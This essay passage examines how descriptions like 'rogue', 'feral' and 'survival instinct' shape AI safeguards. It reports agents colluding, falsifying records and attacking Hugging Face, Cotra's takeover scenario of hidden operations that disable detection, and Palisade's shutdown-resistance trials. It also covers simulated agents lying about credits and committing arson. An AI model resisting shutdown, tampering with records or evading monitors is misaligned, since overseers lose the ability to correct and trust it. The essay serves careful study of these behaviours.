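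That is plausible, but the publication doesn't report which models received this training. The closest evidence about the July agents is an unnamed researcher's remark to the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues say this could explain why agents followed each other's requests, but looking into it was outside their scope. Nobody has publicly established whether the training Brown described covered the research model or GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) describes a reproduction using public models, in which agents rarely asked each other for help but did so much more often when the prompt said they had been trained to collaborate. Slocum, Palan and colleagues call this crude evidence that such training could matter.

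If the July models did have this training, they probably generalised from teamwork that OpenAI wanted to teamwork that it had tried to prevent, much as the model in the reward-hacking study went from cheating to sabotage.

### "Feral"

Ravetz and colleagues at Oxford suggest calling AI "feral", by which they mean something that was once tame, slipped out of control and became worse than wild. They mention the goats that people took to islands, which destroyed the vegetation there. Their longest example is printing, which for a while during the Reformation had consequences that its early users could neither predict nor contain.

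A useful warning from the comparison is that a hurried patch might move bad behaviour somewhere less visible. The July events partly support this. After OpenAI erased the first message board, the agents in the new tests soon had another. They couldn't have read the old messages, so either they came up with the idea independently or the models had picked it up in training. In either case, erasing the board had not removed the tendency.

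But calling the agents "feral" implies that they were once tame, which nobody has shown for the research model. The word also covers both goats and printing presses, even though goats eat the vegetation by themselves and a press does nothing until people print with it. The dispute over "rogue" is largely about which of these an AI agent resembles more, so a word that covers both can't help settle it.

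### What each description would lead people to fix

| Description | Safeguard it suggests | What the safeguard would leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | A global shutdown of advanced AI development (Krueger) | Faulty tests and weak isolation for the models that already exist |
| Bad engineering | Isolation, narrower permissions and legal liability (Montel) | The agents' readiness to attack when they find an opening |
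| An objective without limits | Removing impossible tasks and giving credit for admitting failure | The agents' readiness to help each other break the rules |
| Swarm | Restricting and monitoring messages between agents | Harm done by one agent alone, as in the British test |
| Feral | Attention to weak signals, outside critics and small, reversible changes (Ravetz and colleagues) | The question of which fault to repair first |

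More than one of these explanations can be true. OpenAI plans stronger isolation, closer monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and changes to training and testing. Its report draws lessons for alignment as well as security, which is some evidence that alignment was part of the problem, because the company had an obvious motive to present the attack as a security lapse it could quickly repair. Engineers know a good deal about isolating computers and can remove a broken task once they find it, but they have much less experience getting a model to stop after it has written that something is out of scope.

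### How serious a warning was it?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, has argued in a personal capacity that the incident was a major warning and might be the last clear one. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating was a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked on shared projects over several days, and some of them developed ways to falsify their own records. Cotra says that, compared with those earlier cases, this feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

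In the sequence Cotra has in mind, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and disable the systems meant to detect it. They then draw in newer and more capable models, and gain control as the company hands over more of its work to AI. By then, governments and armies may depend on the same AI systems. She thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within about six months.

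"Half the way" is hard to assess because nobody has a scale for the distance. The evidence is much better for the start of Cotra's sequence than for the end. The July agents cooperated against the rules and tampered with records, but they attacked Hugging Face because of a mistaken belief about a scorer and, as Cotra accepts, made little effort to hide from people. She worries that they could easily have been sneaky if they had focused on human investigators instead of the scorer. That concern is reasonable whether or not anyone calls the agents rogue.

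Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, is far less worried, even though his company was the victim. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that in November he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at close to zero. He was defending open models, which his company distributes, and Exame notes that the figure is a personal estimate, not something the investigation measured. Cotra's "half the way" is also an estimate rather than a measurement, but her forecast about hidden operations, which she made at the end of August 2026, can be checked from early 2027.

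## How does a wrong description lead to the wrong safeguard?

Programmers have long named parts of their software after what they hope those parts will do. The computer scientist McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names *wishful mnemonics*. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* gives the examples UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which programmers may attach to a routine without any evidence that it understands anything or has a goal. McDermott suggested renaming the routine something meaningless, such as G0034, and seeing whether you could still convince anyone that it understood.

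His trick also works on names that express fear. Anyone who had to write "behaviour 34" instead of "self-preservation" would need to say what the model did and under what conditions it stopped, which an engineer needs to know. A vivid name can instead lead to a *misdiagnosis*, which assigns a failure to the wrong cause, so the remedy doesn't address the real one.

### A secret language

In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two programs to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. Each program earned points for the items it ended up with, and the point values differed between the two. The programs first learned to imitate bargaining between people, then practised against each other using reinforcement learning. When both kept learning, their messages drifted from English into odd repetitions such as "to me to me to me". News reports said that the programs had invented a secret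 language and that Facebook had shut them down.

The word "secret" wrongly suggests that the programs had something to hide. Their points depended only on the deal, and nothing in the scoring rewarded readable English. If a repeated phrase helped to close a deal, training would reinforce it whether or not people could understand it. The researchers' remedy was to let only one program learn. Its partner, which they had trained to imitate people, stayed fixed, so private shorthand was little use because the partner couldn't learn it.

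Keeping one partner fixed stopped the drift from English but didn't fully test its cause, because a fixed partner couldn't have learned a deliberately secret code either. A better test would let both programs learn and award points for readable English. If the drift stopped, the scoring would be enough to explain it. Someone who believed the programs were creating a secret code on purpose might switch them off, but the next developer to use the same scoring would get the same drift.

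Calling the messages gibberish could also be a mistake. The number of repetitions might have stood for a number of balls. If so, the programs had a working code that people couldn't read, even though nobody had wanted secrecy. That would matter to anyone who relies on reading agents' messages to supervise them.

### Refusing to stop

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control, gave models simple maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. In early runs, OpenAI's o3 resisted 79 times in 100 without an instruction to allow shutdown, and 7 times in 100 with one.

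Many readers took this as a survival instinct. A model with such an instinct should resist shutdown even when it has no work left to do. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined the written reasoning of another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that it was misguidedly trying to finish what it treated as its main job. When they told it that allowing shutdown took priority over the problems, the resistance disappeared. It also complied every time when they removed the conflict and asked it to shut down. The results of changing the instructions are better evidence than the written reasoning, which can be a poor guide to what drives a model.

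Palisade's researchers agree that the models were mostly trying to complete the task, and say they never claimed otherwise, but they dispute that ambiguity is a sufficient explanation. In one prompt, they told the model in capitals that it must allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and in another they added that this took priority over any other instruction. OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted shutdown.

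Palisade then ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports resistance rates of up to 97% despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Making the instruction clearer and stronger generally affected how often models resisted. But models were less likely to obey it in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, than in the user's message. This fits poorly with the ambiguity explanation, since developers normally expect the system prompt to take priority.

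*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some present systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will probably do so even when this would lead to an existential catastrophe. The maths problems support the first claim but are very weak evidence for the second.

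The results fit better with a learned tendency to put the task first, which unclear instructions make worse, than with ambiguity alone, so rewriting the prompt probably isn't enough. The remedy is to train the model by rewarding it for stopping when told to, even halfway through a task. Meanwhile, the developer needs an off-switch that the model can't reach. The off-switch would be just as useful against a survival instinct. But a developer who blamed such an instinct might also search the training data for stories about machines that fear death, which would probably do little about a tendency to finish maths problems.

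### When a false answer is a good guess

People say that a chatbot *hallucinates* when it confidently states something false. The word suggests a fault in perception, and people often assume the cause is missing knowledge. The obvious remedies are then a larger model, more training text or access to a search engine.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none got the title or the year right. They argue that training would produce some errors even if the training text contained none, because some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, don't follow a learnable pattern the way spelling does. They expect a model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after pre-training if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once.

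That explains why a model doesn't know, but it could still admit this. Kalai and colleagues blame much of the persistent guessing on benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's guess has a probability *p* of being right and an error costs *k* points. Its average score from guessing is:

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a wrong answer loses no points, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, compared with 0 for abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess scores 0.1 − 2.7 = −2.6 on average, so the model does better to abstain. With that penalty, guessing is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

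A model might know 60 of the 100 answers on a test and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always guesses when it doesn't know, it scores 64 on average and makes 36 false statements. If it says it doesn't know, it scores 60 and makes none, but ranks lower when only right answers count. With the 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the average score for guessing falls to −44, while the score without guessing stays at 60.

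This is a strong argument that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but it doesn't show how many of a particular model's errors have this cause. More training text might raise the number of answers the model knows from 60 to 80 out of 100, but the scoring would still reward guessing on the other 20. Penalizing errors won't help much if the model is wrong when it is 95% confident, because it will still answer. The direct test would be to train two copies that differ only in the penalty for errors, then count their false statements on new questions.

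"Hallucination" also has a technical meaning that differs from its ordinary one. *Innovation* (2026) uses a mathematical framework by Kalai and Vempala in which truth is defined only by what the source documents contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one, but not if it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. A developer who eliminated this kind of hallucination would have a model that produced nothing new and could still be wrong.

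### Arson in a simulated town

In May 2026, Emergence AI, a start-up that builds AI agents for businesses, published a simulation in which agents lived together for 15 days. The company described one agent's self-deletion as the "first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate", Verdict reported. The headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) called Claude the safest model and said that Grok had committed 180 crimes and gone extinct within four days. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, listed arson in the simulation as an actual AI incident. The monitor's machine-written explanation, in *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (OECD, 2026), cites harm to "virtual communities and property".

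For *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built five copies of a town, each with ten agents. In each of four towns, a single model ran all the agents, and the fifth used a mixture of models. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it reached zero. They could make laws, write blogs, punch each other, steal credits and set fire to buildings.

| Town | Crimes counted by the company | Agents alive at the end |
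|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

The OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026) misreports even these simple results. It says that Gemini "maintained order", although Gemini's town had by far the most crimes.

The rules forbade violence, theft and arson, and press reports emphasised that the agents broke them anyway. But the instructions also encouraged some of this behaviour. Each agent had a need for "Influence", which, according to its prompt, it could replenish by asserting "social dominance" through actions such as punching, though the prompt added that physical violence was criminal. The "conflict mediator" was told to manufacture conflict and use physical confrontations. The "resource strategist" could use its resources to "destabilize rivals".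 Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. That is reasonable to study, but this design makes the crimes poor evidence that agents left alone turn violent.

According to Verdict's figures, 507 of the 683 crimes in the Gemini town were physical conflicts, the kind of crime the prompt offered a reward for. Another 111 were arsons, for which it offered no such reward. So the prompt may explain a lot of the violence, but not all of the crime.

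In an interview for Verdict, Mishra asked the company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, how he knew that the differences came from the models rather than from prompts or tools. Nitta replied that the experiment had held everything else constant, though he accepted that prompts and tools also matter. This is a good answer about why the towns differed, but it doesn't explain why there was so much crime, because every town had the same encouragement to punch. To find that out, the company would have to run the same models with neutral job descriptions and no reward for punching.

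We also don't know how much chance contributed. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each setup "several times" with similar overall outcomes, but they don't give the number, and they report only one representative run of each. Ten agents in one town aren't ten independent tests, since a single early punch can start a feud. The counts are also inconsistent. For the mixed town, the company reports 352 crimes and the paper 237, and the paper gives two figures for arsons by an agent called Flora, 28 and 56. Akkil and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, which Angelo's headline does.

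#### Did Claude learn crime from its neighbours?

The most worrying claim is about the mixed town. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* states that peaceful Claude agents adopted intimidation and theft there, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Only one of the town's two Claude agents committed any violations. That agent, Kade, made one threat and committed two thefts in 4,122 actions. All three were against Flora, which had burned down Kade's home twice.

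Retaliation explains the Claude agents' behavior at least as well as learning does. Nobody burned anything down in the all-Claude town, so its agents had nothing similar to retaliate for. The company could test this explanation by adding a scripted arsonist to that town and, separately, by putting Claude agents among criminals that left them alone. If the Claude agents retaliated in the first test and stayed peaceful in the second, the claim about contaminated norms would be wrong.

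The paper also reports that Grok's violation rate fell from 4.6% in its own town to 0.4% in the mixed one, and suggests that better-behaved neighbours restrained it. But Grok filled only three of the ten jobs there, and was neither the conflict mediator nor the resource strategist. Job descriptions can't explain everything, because the mixed town's mediator, a Gemini agent, committed few violations. Still, a fair comparison would require swapping the models between jobs and running the town again. According to the company's own account, crime in the mixed town levelled off when seven of the ten agents had died, yet Akkil and colleagues wonder whether it levelled off because the agents had developed some restraint.

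#### The agent that voted itself out

The "self-termination" also happened in the mixed town. An agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The town's rules already allowed agents to remove one another by a 70% vote, and Mira also voted to remove its partner. The same model wrote the diary while playing the same character, so the diary isn't independent evidence of a wish to die.

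reamby, in *The World that deleted itself*, makes the sensible point that the outcomes depended on a world that particular people had designed. But the essay then treats Mira's vote as a considered judgement that the environment was no longer worth living in, which takes the company's description further still. A better approach would be to replay the moment of the vote many times and change only the name on the motion. If the model voted just as readily to remove some other agent, the vote would be poor evidence of any attitude to its own existence.

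#### What the company recommends

Nitta concluded that no amount of "model-level guardrails" could keep such systems predictable. His company advocates *formal verification*, which means mathematically proving that software can't break specified rules. It has a financial interest in his conclusion because it is developing products that combine formal verification with language models. Nitta also gave executives advice that doesn't require buying anything, such as limiting permissions and maintaining human oversight.

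The simulation couldn't test his recommendation because it didn't compare towns with and without the verified safeguard. Agents in the Claude town committed no crimes with only the ordinary safeguards, which doesn't fit well with the idea that those safeguards are hopeless. The paper has a better argument, similar to Desai and Riedl's, for blocking forbidden actions in software. A developer could prevent all arson in the simulation by removing the arson tool. But that wouldn't have saved the GPT-5-mini agents, which died because they failed to look after themselves. It also wouldn't stop agents from lying to each other in ordinary speech, which happened in the Claude town too.

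### How to test a claim about intentions

Most of these stories include a claim about what a system wanted. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute propose stricter tests for such claims in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). Their paper is about *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want.

They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan for the first time, and many people thought this showed linguistic creativity. Herb Terrace, who had hoped for the same from a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that trainers were unconsciously prompting the right ones. Nim may also have learned only that making lots of signs brought food sooner.

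From this history, Summerfield and colleagues draw four recommendations:

- *Count how often it happens.* A striking transcript can illustrate a behaviour but can't tell us how common it is.
- *Include a control condition.* One well-known study told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and found that they did. The result fits the dull explanation that models follow instructions.
- *Say in advance what would count as evidence.* A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, but some may just have been bad moves.
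- *Use mental words only when the evidence supports them.* Deception, for example, requires an agent to mislead someone while it privately represents the truth accurately.

Their best suggestion is to change a test's story and keep its structure. Many shutdown tests give a model two conflicting instructions, so a comparison test could give it a similar conflict over which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavers just as much, the shutdown result needs no special explanation in terms of survival. It would still be a practical problem, because we need a machine to stop when we tell it to.

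Some might object that one example is enough to reveal a worst case. Summerfield and colleagues reply that an example can flag a risk but can't show whether the behaviour will recur. They concede that AI changes much faster than chimpanzees do, and that researchers may sometimes have to publish before running every control. Some people would accept any hint of scheming as evidence when the stakes are catastrophic, but Summerfield and colleagues think this invites groupthink. They are right that high stakes don't make a hint of scheming more convincing, though weak evidence can still justify a precaution that is easy to take.

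They are less convincing when they play down the risk from systems that can scheme but have no tendency to do so, on the grounds that "you can tell them what to do". Criminals could also give such systems instructions. Their complaint about contrived scenarios has also lost some force since OpenAI's agents attacked a real company in July 2026, but counts and controls are still needed.

### "Just autocomplete" and "only a bug"

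We should apply the same tests to descriptions that play AI down. "Just autocomplete" is roughly true of how a language model produces text, but we can't use it to predict which continuation a model will produce, or to explain why two models continue the same text differently. In the simulated towns, Claude and Gemini had identical instructions and both were completing text, yet one committed no crimes and the other committed hundreds.

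People who call a model "autocomplete" may mean that it only imitates patterns in its training text, so its bad behaviour will stop when the prompt no longer suggests it. We can check this by giving identical prompts to two copies of a model that differ only in their later training. Researchers made a very similar comparison in the experiments on emergent misalignment, and found that further training on flawed code changed how models answered unrelated questions. A developer who dismissed those answers as autocomplete might keep adjusting prompts when the problem was in the fine-tuning data.

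Summerfield and colleagues offer a subtler version of this view. They compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray people on stage is weak evidence of the actor's own beliefs. This is a good reason not to infer a model's personality from one test. But an agent with access to email or a bank account can do the same damage whether it is playing a part or acting on a sincere belief.

Calling a behaviour "only a bug" usually means that one local fault caused it and that fixing that fault will be enough. Sometimes this is right. When agents begged for credits and claimed to have none, Akkil and colleagues had to consider whether the agents were seeing an out-of-date balance. That would have been an honest mistake, and correcting the display would have fixed it. The researchers checked the claims against the simulation's records. One Grok agent held about 15 credits, which it never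 used to recharge, while it repeatedly announced that it was dying and needed one more. It did this for long enough to rule out an outdated balance.

The Claude town had 18 confirmed false claims of this kind, more than any other, despite its perfect record on crime. That count overstates how widespread the problem was, because a lie told to five agents counts as five. Even so, someone who looked only at the crime figures would have concluded that Claude's agents needed no correction. Fixing the display wouldn't have helped either. A developer would need to find out whether training had rewarded successful begging, or whether the model had learned the tactic from human text and used it when credits were scarce.

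The same check also cleared some agents. An automated classifier had flagged 16 statements in the Gemini town as deceptive, but the researchers could confirm only 5. At least one false alarm was a true complaint about theft and arson. Using the raw flags as a training signal could have taught agents to stop reporting crimes.

### A short procedure

Before anyone chooses a safeguard on the strength of a description, they can work through three steps:

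1. State the cause that the description implies, in a form that could be false. "It went rogue" is too vague, but "it resists shutdown because it tries to preserve itself" is clear enough.
2. Work out what this cause predicts that the most plausible rival doesn't.
3. Change only the condition on which they disagree, and decide beforehand which result would count against the claim. Then repeat the test often enough to measure a rate.

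The table applies these steps to the inflating descriptions and the deflating ones.

| Cause claimed | What it predicts | Control that could refute it | Safeguard to consider if the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bots wanted a secret language | They drift from English even when English earns points | Reward readable English while both programs learn | Better scoring |
| The model wants to survive | It resists even with no task left to finish | Order a shutdown when there is no unfinished work | Training to stop mid-task |
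| The chatbot only lacks knowledge | It makes as many false statements when errors cost points | Train two copies that differ only in the penalty | Credit for admitting ignorance |
| Claude learned crime from its neighbours | It commits crimes without provocation | Surround it with criminals that leave it alone | Training and rules for handling provocation |
| It was only a bug | The behaviour stops everywhere once someone fixes the fault | Offer the same temptation in a different setup | Changes to the model's training |
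| It is just autocomplete | Later training makes no difference to the behaviour | Give the same prompts to copies with different training | A search of the later training for the cause |

A company can apply a safeguard that works whatever the cause before anyone runs these tests. For example, it can remove an agent's access to the payment system on the day the agent misuses it. If someone then finds a faulty setting, the company shouldn't restore access unless the agent also behaves well with the fault still there and nothing valuable within reach.
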